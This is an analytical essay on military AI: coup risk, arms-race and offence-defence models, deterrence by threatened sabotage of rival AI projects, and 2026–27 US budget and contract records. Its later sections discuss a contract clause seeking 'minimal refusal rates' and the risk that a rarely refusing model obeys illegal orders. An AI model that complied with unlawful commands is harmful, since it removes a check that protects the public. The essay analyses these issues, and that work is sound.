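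Forethought's own proposals rely on this possibility. It proposes that military AI follow the law, that several suppliers build it, and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. It more tentatively suggests banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. But officials may disagree about what the law requires during a constitutional crisis, and a machine whose only information comes from them is easier to fool than a person. A determined leader could also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist some attempts to do so, and that many would-be plotters act only when they see an easy opportunity.

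### An elite that no longer needs the public

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho gives another reason for the rich to stop supporting democracy. He draws on research that found European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power to prevent unrest, because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. The elites also had an interest in educated and healthy workers.

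Carvalho's next premise is that AI and humanoid robots could supply both production and military power. A country's strength would then no longer depend on the size, health and skill of its population, and the elite would lose its material interest in paying for schools, hospitals or a basic income. He compares this with feudalism, where a lord specialised in violence but could not grow his own food or run his estate, so he needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith. An owner of enough robots might need none of these workers.

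He presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. It could happen even if AI is not dominated by a few companies, because cheap and widely available models could replace workers and soldiers just as well. It would require capable robots as well as capable software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 with mass production, but adds that the robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

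Carvalho also mentions a case where military technology made ordinary people more useful to the state. In nineteenth-century Japan, conscripted peasants with rifles and artillery could defeat the samurai, who had trained for years with swords. Cheap drones might have a similar effect if many people can build and fly them. A ruler with an automated police force could then face a better-armed public, whereas expensive systems that only a government can run would favour the ruler.

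### Who could still refuse

Machines need repairs, spare parts, software and electricity, and the people who provide these might refuse. Carvalho reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 92 percent of the world's advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML makes the equipment for printing them. He discusses this dependence as an obstacle to AI progress, but it also gives the two companies and their governments influence over any army that needs new chips. Software developers can withhold updates, and some AI engineers are unwilling to do military work.

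These refusals usually take effect more slowly than a soldier's. A police officer who refuses to use force can affect a protest the same day, while a chipmaker that stops deliveries affects how many machines the ruler can build next year. A force with a month's supply of parts and fuel can operate without its suppliers for a month, and a coup may be over in a day. Suppliers are therefore a better check on long-term repression than on a sudden seizure of power. Forethought argues that advanced AI could eventually design and manufacture weapons without any human workers. The support staff in the table would then be unnecessary too, but this would take far more automation than replacing soldiers.

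Rulers also depend on citizens for taxes. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall sharply if AI puts many people out of work, just as more of them need welfare payments. Governments would have to collect more from AI companies, which could demand a say in how the money is spent. Rulers would then need the cooperation of a few companies instead of millions of taxpayers. A few companies can refuse more effectively than scattered individuals, but their reasons may have nothing to do with the public's interests.

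Courts and legislatures could also restrain the ruler. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that the economy, culture and the state can keep one another in check, and reply that harm can also spread between them. For example, companies already lobby governments to act against the public interest. If the state taxed AI profits and distributed the money, citizens would depend on the state for their income and find it harder to oppose. These examples show that the checks can fail, but not that they would all fail together. Courts are probably the most vulnerable, because they rely on others to enforce their rulings.

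Foreign allies can withhold chips, bases or trade, and a ruler cannot dismiss them. But Carvalho expects other democracies to become more dependent on American AI for their security, so they could restrain a small state more easily than they could restrain the United States.

### Fewer conscripts

Automation also benefits people who would otherwise have to fight. It spares conscripts years of service and possibly death. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that the need for motivated mass armies encouraged states to extend political rights, so needing fewer conscripts could reduce citizens' influence. But Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and both continued to hold free elections. Both states still needed volunteers, workers and taxpayers, which suggests that citizens' influence is most at risk when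 a state stops needing people in several roles at once.

A government could also automate only some of its forces. Forethought tentatively proposes a ban that would leave domestic insurrections to human soldiers but still let machines fight foreign armies. Conscripts would be safer at the front, and a ruler who wanted to fire on a crowd would still need people willing to do it. The country would have to pay for a human force that it might seldom use and make sure that nobody could use the machines at the border inside the country.

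## Theory of arms races and of attack against defence

The bargaining model takes each side's weapons as given, but governments choose what to build with their rivals in mind. Theories of arms races explain why two states may keep building even when both would rather spend less. Some also explain why states might take risks with the technology.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe. For example, state A might buy 1,000 drones to guard its border. State B cannot be sure that A will never send them across, so it buys 1,000 too. Both have paid for drones, and neither is safer. This can happen even if neither government wants a war, because most weapons that can defend can also attack.

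AI makes defensive purchases harder to recognise. The American Reaper drone has a remote pilot, but Horowitz points out in *Artificial intelligence international competition and the balance of power* that a version flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside. A state could therefore convert one version into the other with a software update that its rival would not see.

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic account of the security dilemma in 1978. He argued that the dilemma gets worse as attacking gets easier, because states then have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first (summarised in Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*). The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully.

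Some theorists dispute that making attack easier always leaves states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage. If defence is much easier, a small army is enough to keep the peace. If attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short and do relatively little damage. When attackers have only a moderate advantage, states need large arsenals to deter each other, and the wars that still happen are large. This result concerns states' total losses from arming and fighting, so it is compatible with Jervis's claim that easy attack makes war more likely. It offers little reassurance to states with nuclear weapons, for which a quick war could be the most destructive of all.

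### Cutting safety to get ahead

Rivals can compete by taking less care as well as by spending more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for a race to build the first very powerful AI between "teams", which could be companies or states.

Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team does not mind who wins if its enmity is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

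Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and the enmity between them is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can overtake by choosing a level just under 0.4, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the other team would have to go below 0.2 to win. Its expected value would then be slightly less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing, so it lets the leader win.

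The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 0.8. Halving the enmity lowers that probability to 0.6, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. The leader takes risks to stay ahead of the weaker team, even though the weaker team never wins.

The size of the lead varies, so Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the average risk when capabilities are random. The table applies them to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

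| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team seldom wins when there are many teams.

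Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because a small cut in safety would probably not change who wins. A team that knows its rival is right behind it has more reason to cut safety, since a small cut could decide the race. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's parameters. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 42 percent risk when all capabilities are public and a 56 percent risk when each team knows only its own.

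This is compatible with the bargaining model, in which better information can prevent a war, because the two models are about different dangers. Information about a rival's strength can help states agree on who gets a province and also tempt them to rush a dangerous technology.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the first team to finish gets everything, but most military AI has no finishing line. An army whose targeting software is a month behind can still catch up, so it has less reason to skip a test. The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. In practice, a faulty weapon often harms its owner first, which gives other armies a reason to wait and let a rival take the risk. Finally, the teams in the model choose their safety levels without negotiating, inspecting one another or punishing anyone who neglects safety, although Armstrong and colleagues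 suggest that teams could merge or agree on common aims.

Other assumptions may make the model too optimistic. It excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as an expression of that preference. They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The model also assumes that every team estimates the danger correctly, but a team that underestimated it would probably take more risks.

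Armies could also trade caution for speed in battle. Scharre described this pressure in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He quoted a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, about how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. If the faster side wins, its enemy has to remove human checks too. Scharre compared this to stock exchanges, where trading programs have caused sudden crashes. Nobody can halt a war the way exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently.

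This race needs no end point, so it fits military AI better than a race to build one all-powerful system. But it requires speed to matter more than accuracy. Speed does matter more when shooting down a missile, which is why warships have had automatic modes for this since at least the 1980s. This is much less true of deciding whether to start a war, and Scharre thinks that armies can still choose how to use the technology.

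### How the balance changes as both sides build more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that AI can favour attack at one level of investment and defence at another, even if both sides invest equally and the technology stays the same.

One of their examples is the search for flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw that the defender has not found. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random. On average, the defender finds one of the attacker's 10, leaving 9 usable. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker has 25 usable flaws, but it has only 9 if each side finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. In general, the attacker has, on average, *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws, where *N* is the total number, *A* is how many the attacker finds and *D* is how many the defender finds. Investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

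Their model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern. A small defending army leaves gaps along the border, and an attacker can concentrate its forces at one of them. If both armies grow enough, the defender can cover the whole border. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend its Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, and German forces took advantage of the gap in 1940.

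The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Slow repairs would help the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues note that power and water systems can go years without an update because they have to keep running. If the operator repairs only half of the flaws it finds, and each side finds all 100, the attacker can still use 50. At that repair rate, improving both sides' tools never reduces the number of flaws the attacker can use. A browser that updates itself every few weeks could therefore become safer while a power station becomes more vulnerable.

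Some weapons do not follow the pattern either. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. If the enemy fires 10 missiles, about 2 get through, and if it fires 100, about 20 do. The attacker therefore gains as both sides fire more. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

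Drones might be different because defending drones could hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and the effect matters less if guns do most of the defending. Their calculation uses numbers of drones rather than spending, and a defender that can afford only a tenth as many drones as the attacker may never reach the point where greater numbers help it.

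If they are right, cheap mass production could make the security dilemma worse before making it better. Both sides would become more vulnerable as they built more drones, and each would see that as a reason to build still more.

### Does being first matter?

Racing makes sense only if the winner gains a lasting advantage. Scharre's four battlegrounds (data, computing hardware, talent and institutions) are inputs to AI development, so a country with more of them should be able to build better systems and can hold back a rival by refusing to sell it chips.

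Horowitz puts more weight on whether a military can reorganise itself around a new technology. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it used carrier planes mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed. AI that labels drone video is easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's career, but an air force run by fighter pilots will find it harder to replace crewed aircraft with swarms.

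Horowitz also asks how quickly rivals can copy an advance. Commercial technology tends to spread fast, so being first brings little advantage, while technology that only militaries want, such as stealth, spreads more slowly. He leaves open which of these military AI would resemble, but suggests that very high computing costs could limit the most advanced systems to a few rich countries.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity makes a country powerful by spreading through many industries over decades. Countries that train large numbers of ordinary engineers gain the most, even if other countries make the first breakthroughs. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, for example, but the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

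A ban on selling advanced chips to China has different effects under each account. In Scharre's, it deprives China of a main input to AI. In Horowitz's, it does little for an American army that keeps using AI as a better way to spot targets. In Ding's, it matters mostly if it stops Chinese hospitals, factories and banks from using AI, and those uses may not require the best chips.

These accounts can be compatible because they cover different periods. Computing power may decide who trains the best model this year, while organisation decides who fights better in five years and diffusion decides who is richer in thirty. Scharre includes institutions among his inputs, and he told 80,000 Hours that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first.

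If Horowitz and Ding are right, a country that comes second can catch up, and the race model overstates the reward for cutting safety. Their historical examples, however, involve technologies that could not improve themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing AI research without people might fit a decade of development into a year. A country with a year's lead could then be far ahead before its rivals had begun to reorganise. The disagreement about how urgent the race is therefore largely concerns whether automated research would speed up progress that much.

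### Smaller wars as testing grounds

States can also learn how useful military AI is by watching other people's wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars, in which they include the war in Ukraine, act as testing grounds for military AI. These wars, they say, speed up its development and spread, which fuels an arms race between the great powers and makes a war between them more likely.

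There is good evidence that wars speed up the development and spread of military technology. Both armies in Ukraine have cut the time it takes to develop new systems from years to months. Kempkey and colleagues cite estimates that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and report that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build Iranian-designed drones in Russia. Iran applies lessons from those drones' use in Ukraine to weapons it later gives to armed groups in the Middle East. Much of this evidence concerns drones in general, though, and the spread of piloted drones shows little about the spread of AI.

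Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely, but they see three ways it could. Governments might conclude that AI favours attackers and strike before a rival does, or AI might leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis. Arms races are also most dangerous between existing rivals, such as the United States and China.

But they raise serious objections to their own argument. The war in Ukraine may have shown that defence has the advantage, since cheap drones make massed tank attacks ruinously expensive. That would make other governments less eager to attack. Scharre argued in 2021 that "arms race" is the wrong name for the competition, because AI is not a weapon that anyone can count and military spending on it was growing far more slowly than in past arms races. He thought it looked more like an ordinary security dilemma. His spending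 comparison may now be out of date. Arms races also do not reliably lead to war, and some of the spending may be modernisation that would have happened anyway.

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that an increased risk of great-power war is plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest. This caution is justified. Testing weapons in a real war also gives every observer evidence about what they can do. In the bargaining model, this could remove some of the uncertainty that leads to war, but not uncertainty about systems that nobody has used yet.

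### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to discourage the most dangerous racing. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation. His co-authors are Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier.

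Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state which tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. It can dictate terms to everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and it puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project, whether by secretly corrupting a training run, bombing a data centre or something in between. If every government expects such an attack, none will try to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues say the leading AI powers are already in this position, though they think keeping it stable will take work. They recommend that states tell each other which actions would bring which response, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

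In terms of the race model, the threat of sabotage gives the team that is behind an alternative to cutting its own safety, and it takes away much of the leader's reward for hurrying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this as an advantage of the proposal, because both sides would slow down, but adds that the threat depends on how easy sabotage is. If AI developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and spies, only a missile strike will work, which the paper considers a dangerously unstable basis for deterrence.

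In an invented example, B believes that A's project has a 30 percent chance of letting A dominate B, which B counts as a loss of 100. Leaving the project alone therefore means an expected loss of 30. A cyberattack would stop the project at a loss to B of 10, including the risk of retaliation, so B's threat to attack is believable. If A then secures its systems and only missiles would work, at a loss to B of 50, B is better off doing nothing and A can carry on. But if the chance of domination rises to 80 percent as the project nears completion, B is better off using missiles. Better security has then prevented the early cyberattack but not the later missile attack, which does B more harm.

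B must also know what the chance is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can disable them, and adds that states could improve both abilities. Seeing enough will be hard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that inspectors under a Cold War treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. A satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its computers are training a superintelligence or running a bank's customer service.

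Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause in AI development partly because nobody could verify it. Their own proposal, which relies on the threat of sabotage, has a similar problem. A rival state can act on suspicion, which a treaty inspector cannot, but it may then attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In the race model, letting rivals see each other's progress could also tempt them to cut back on safety, and the threat of sabotage would have to outweigh that temptation.

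Past cases give the proposal mixed support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States do sometimes sabotage a rival's project, as when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear facilities. But neither the damage nor the fear of sabotage ended Iran's programme. An AI developer could likewise repair its systems and restart a training run, so a saboteur might have to attack repeatedly.

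The threat must also influence whoever decides to build the system, which in AI is usually a company. To avoid an attack, a government would have to know what its own companies were training and be able to stop them.

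## Budget and contract records of what states buy

The theories so far assume that governments will buy military AI. Budgets and contracts are the best public evidence of how much they want to buy, what kind, and from whom. The United States publishes unusually detailed figures. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), 44 percent more than the year before.

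The request included $53.6 billion for drones and $58.5 billion for AI and command networks. The second amount includes $46 billion for AI computing that the government would own. Together, the two amounts total $112.1 billion, or about 8 percent of the whole request.

### What the money would buy

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) divides the $58.5 billion into four parts. The largest, $46 billion, is for what the Pentagon calls its AI Arsenal. Another $6.8 billion would add AI to weapons, vehicles and office work, using both commercial products and the Pentagon's own. The Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which help commanders combine data and direct weapons, would get $2.3 billion, and AI research would get $2.2 billion. These parts add up to $57.3 billion, and the book does not explain the other $1.2 billion.

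Research makes up less than 4 percent of the Pentagon's AI request. Most of the rest would pay for computers and for adapting AI to military work, which is consistent with the Pentagon buying technology that others have developed. Its overall science and technology budget would fall by 8 percent, to $25.7 billion, partly because a 2025 law had already funded some of the work.

The Pentagon now buys graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in separate batches for separate projects. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls this inefficient and proposes a shared system that intelligence agencies would also use. It would have a central site for training models, regional computing centres next to the main military commands, and computers in containers for use near the fighting. Contractors would own and run some of the sites, and the plan also covers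 commercial capacity for busy periods.

With its own training site, the Pentagon would depend less on frontier developers for computing power. It would still need people who can train a frontier model, and most of them work for those developers. The budget documents do not specify whether the Pentagon intends to train such a model itself or only adapt existing ones.

Only $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion drone request would buy the drones themselves, for use in the air, on land and at sea. Another $14.4 billion would go on defending more than 250 sites against drones. Moving and supplying drones, which includes leasing sites and buying thousands of containers, would take $13.5 billion, and people and exercises $4.3 billion. The remaining $4.5 billion, or 8 percent, would go on software that lets drones work together, which is the only part of the request that is plainly about AI.

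These figures are not enough to work out how many drones the Pentagon would get. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes an official who spoke of innovation "in terms of weeks" and did not want to keep buying one design forever. Research money allows the Pentagon to buy changing designs, he said, but it does not usually pay for a large batch of one item.

The same total is also labelled differently in different documents. The Department of War says it wants over $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three times what it spent in 2026. In the overview book, $20.6 billion covers all defences against drones, including the $14.4 billion. In the department's *Budget Overview* (2026) slides, $20.6 billion covers other autonomous systems, on top of the $53.6 billion. Either someone mislabelled the figure or two groups of programmes happen to have the same total.

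### Money that depended on a separate bill

Congress normally funds the Pentagon through an annual appropriations act, which in practice needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The administration asked for $1.1 trillion this way and the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority.

The second part of the request contained all $53.6 billion for drones and all $46 billion for computing. Two smaller AI items brought the total to $102.5 billion. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said that officials had used the separate bill for one-time increases and wanted more flexibility about when to commit the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

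Senior members of the president's own party disliked the plan. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another such bill. Defense Daily's *McConnell* reports that two leading Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed the plan, and that one of them, Senator Mitch McConnell, said it was "safe to conclude" that it would not happen. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated".

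The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes problems with funding defence through reconciliation. Companies build factories when they expect orders every year, so a single large payment does little to persuade them to build. When Congress fails to agree on a budget, it passes stopgap laws that extend last year's regular funding but not reconciliation money. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence funds.

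The committees then decided how much to provide through the regular budget. The table compares their figures in billions of dollars. It includes Golden Dome, a planned missile defence for the United States that also relied on the separate bill for funding.

| Programme | Regular request | Separate-bill request | House committee | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (drones) | 1.0 | 53.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 extra |
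| Government-owned AI computing | none | 46.0 | none | no figure reported |
| Golden Dome | 0.4 | 17.5 | 0.4 | 9.4 |

The bill that the House committee approved in June also gave $1.4 billion to a task force that defends against small drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its November draft, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $2 billion more for the same task force. If the extra $3 billion for the drone group is added to the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about 7 percent of the $54.6 billion the administration wanted for it.

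Senators moved nearly $69 billion from the separate request into the regular budget, so they were willing to save programmes they considered important. They moved about half of the Golden Dome money but very little of the money for the drone plan. MeriTalk's account of the draft mentions no money for AI data centres, although a news summary could have left out a small amount.

*Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) compares the Senate figure with everything the administration wanted, and by that measure it is a cut. But the Senate committee offered more than twenty times the regular request for Golden Dome and perhaps four times the regular request for the drone group.

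None of this was law by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) marked its text of 15 November as a draft. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the White House was already asking for exemptions in the next stopgap law, that President Trump insisted his request "cannot be cut!", and that reconciliation seemed to have no way forward. The $46 billion for computing was still a request, with no agreed source of funding.

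Some AI spending is also in parts of the budget where people seldom look for it. The Congressional Research Service lists only $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal. Its study leaves out construction, classified programmes and the accounts that pay for daily operations, which may explain the missing $16.5 billion, though the Service does not say so. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that commands buy most of their AI software from those operating accounts, where it competes with training and maintenance for money. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 drained those accounts. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, but set none of it aside for AI software.

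Lackey acknowledges a commercial interest in this argument because he works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the Pentagon, but the accounting problem is real. Kempkey and colleagues argued that smaller wars speed up military AI. A war can also delay software purchases at headquarters, because the same accounts have to pay for fuel and repairs.

### A drone group and a planned command

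The drone money would go to the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group's task is to coordinate and advance unmanned systems, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, also announced a new command for autonomous warfare. It was originally planned as a sub-unified command, which is part of a larger command.

By December the plan had grown. Defense Daily describes a memo of 3 December that sets out steps towards a US Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, led by a four-star general or admiral, the highest rank in peacetime. Officials would choose a leader for the president to nominate by early January. They also wanted Congress to give the command some of the powers of an armed service, such as buying its own equipment.

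Horowitz's example of the British navy's neglected aircraft carriers suggests why the Pentagon might want a separate drone command. It would give drone officers a budget and a career that did not depend on people who fly fighters. But the rest of the armed forces might then treat drones as somebody else's job.

The head of the House Armed Services Committee had signalled doubts about the command, and Defense Daily described its support in the annual defence policy bill as tenuous. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed restricting the drone group's money and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports. Senate appropriators spread their drone money across the armed services instead of concentrating it in a single command, so that every service would have to adapt.

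### Contracts with frontier developers

A contract ceiling is the most the government may pay under a contract, and actual payments can be far lower. Albon reported that the four contracts the Pentagon signed with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2025 each had a ceiling of $200 million. The ceilings total $800 million, less than 1 percent of the $102.5 billion that the Pentagon later requested for drones and AI in the separate bill.

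The money was for prototypes. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through its lawsuit. The government had blacked out much of the text, but the papers show that the companies agreed to develop tools for logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Biddle found that all four agreements also provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other, so the Pentagon was getting more than a software licence, and the developers could learn how armed forces use their models. How much that helps the developers depends on what information they may keep and reuse.

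In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, the separate systems that carry secret information. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* names Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, was not among them. The Pentagon did not say what it was paying, and some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts.

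An announcement like this is weak evidence of spending, but it shows what kind of supplier the Pentagon wants. The eight include firms that rent out computing power and firms that build models. A person familiar with Nvidia's deal said it covers the company's Nemotron models, not the chips it is best known for.

The most disputed of The Intercept's papers is a version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, which contains the request for "minimal refusal rates". Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making explosives. An army engineer has good reasons to ask about explosives, so the Pentagon could want fewer refusals for legitimate purposes. But a model that seldom refuses might also comply with an illegal order, and would then provide less of the restraint on government that human refusals are said to provide.

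It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to the clause. The company says it rejected the wording, the Pentagon removed it, and The Intercept has an early draft. Biddle gives several reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the statement hours later and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

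The papers are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but they do little to show whether it got it. Two versions with the same label would explain everything both sides have said. The signed contract, if published, would show whether the clause was included.

### How the sums compare with private money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI computing is about 6 percent of that.

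Even this comparison overstates the Pentagon's relative spending, because the companies planned to spend their money in a single year, while the request covers several. If the Pentagon spread the $46 billion evenly over three years, it would spend about 2 percent as much each year as the four companies planned for 2026. The Pentagon also needs Congress to approve the money, whereas the companies control their own budgets. On the other hand, not all of the companies' $725 billion is for AI, and they have to serve customers around the world. An army that only wants to run models for its own staff needs far fewer computers.

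The contracts are even smaller relative to the developers' income. OpenAI's contract is worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of up to $100 million a year. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion, so the contract would account for at most half a percent of it. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, which would reduce the share to at most a quarter of a percent.

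Losing this contract would therefore barely affect OpenAI's income. Any power the Pentagon has over frontier developers must come mainly from other sources, such as the prospect of larger contracts or the threat of excluding a company from other government work.

Lackey writes that most newer defence firms need government contracts to repay their investors, although the whole sector receives less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract money. The Pentagon can easily do without most of these firms, so they are likely to be more willing than OpenAI or Google to accept whatever terms it offers.

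### China and Britain

China publishes no comparable breakdown of its military budget. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have instead studied notices in which the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, announces what it is buying and from whom.

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, rather than large state-owned arms makers. The paper estimated that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

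McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 for a second CSET report, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. State-owned arms groups such as China Electronics Technology Group were among the leading individual suppliers. But most of the organisations that won more than one contract were firms with no declared state ownership, and about two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010.

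China's armed forces seem to buy from young civilian firms much as the Pentagon does, but public contract notices probably exaggerate these firms' role because they omit secret purchases, and established arms makers are likely to get more of that work. Counting contracts also gives an order for translation software the same weight as one for a targeting system. The $1.6 billion estimate is too old, and too dependent on what China chose to publish, to compare with an American budget request for 2027.

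Britain's plans are smaller but easier to find. In its *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), the British government promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. This spending resembles the Pentagon's $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network more than the Pentagon's AI Arsenal. The review does not separate the money for AI from the money for radios, cables and ordinary software.

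### Secret budgets and the label "AI"

Part of the American budget is also secret. One of the smaller items in the separate request is $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", which is more than the entire request for AI research. According to the public description, the money would accelerate disruptive capabilities, but the details are classified, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it would pay for cyberattacks, drone swarms or something else. Some details of the drone plan are also classified, and other secret programmes may not appear in the public figures under any recognisable name.

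Another problem is that officials can stretch the label "AI". A strict count of the American request might include only AI research, drone software and fitting AI into military systems, which comes to $13.5 billion. Adding the AI Arsenal raises the total to $59.5 billion, and adding all the drones, the defences against them, the containers and the command networks raises it to $112.1 billion. Even the broadest count leaves out the image-recognition software inside a missile if the Pentagon pays for it as ammunition.

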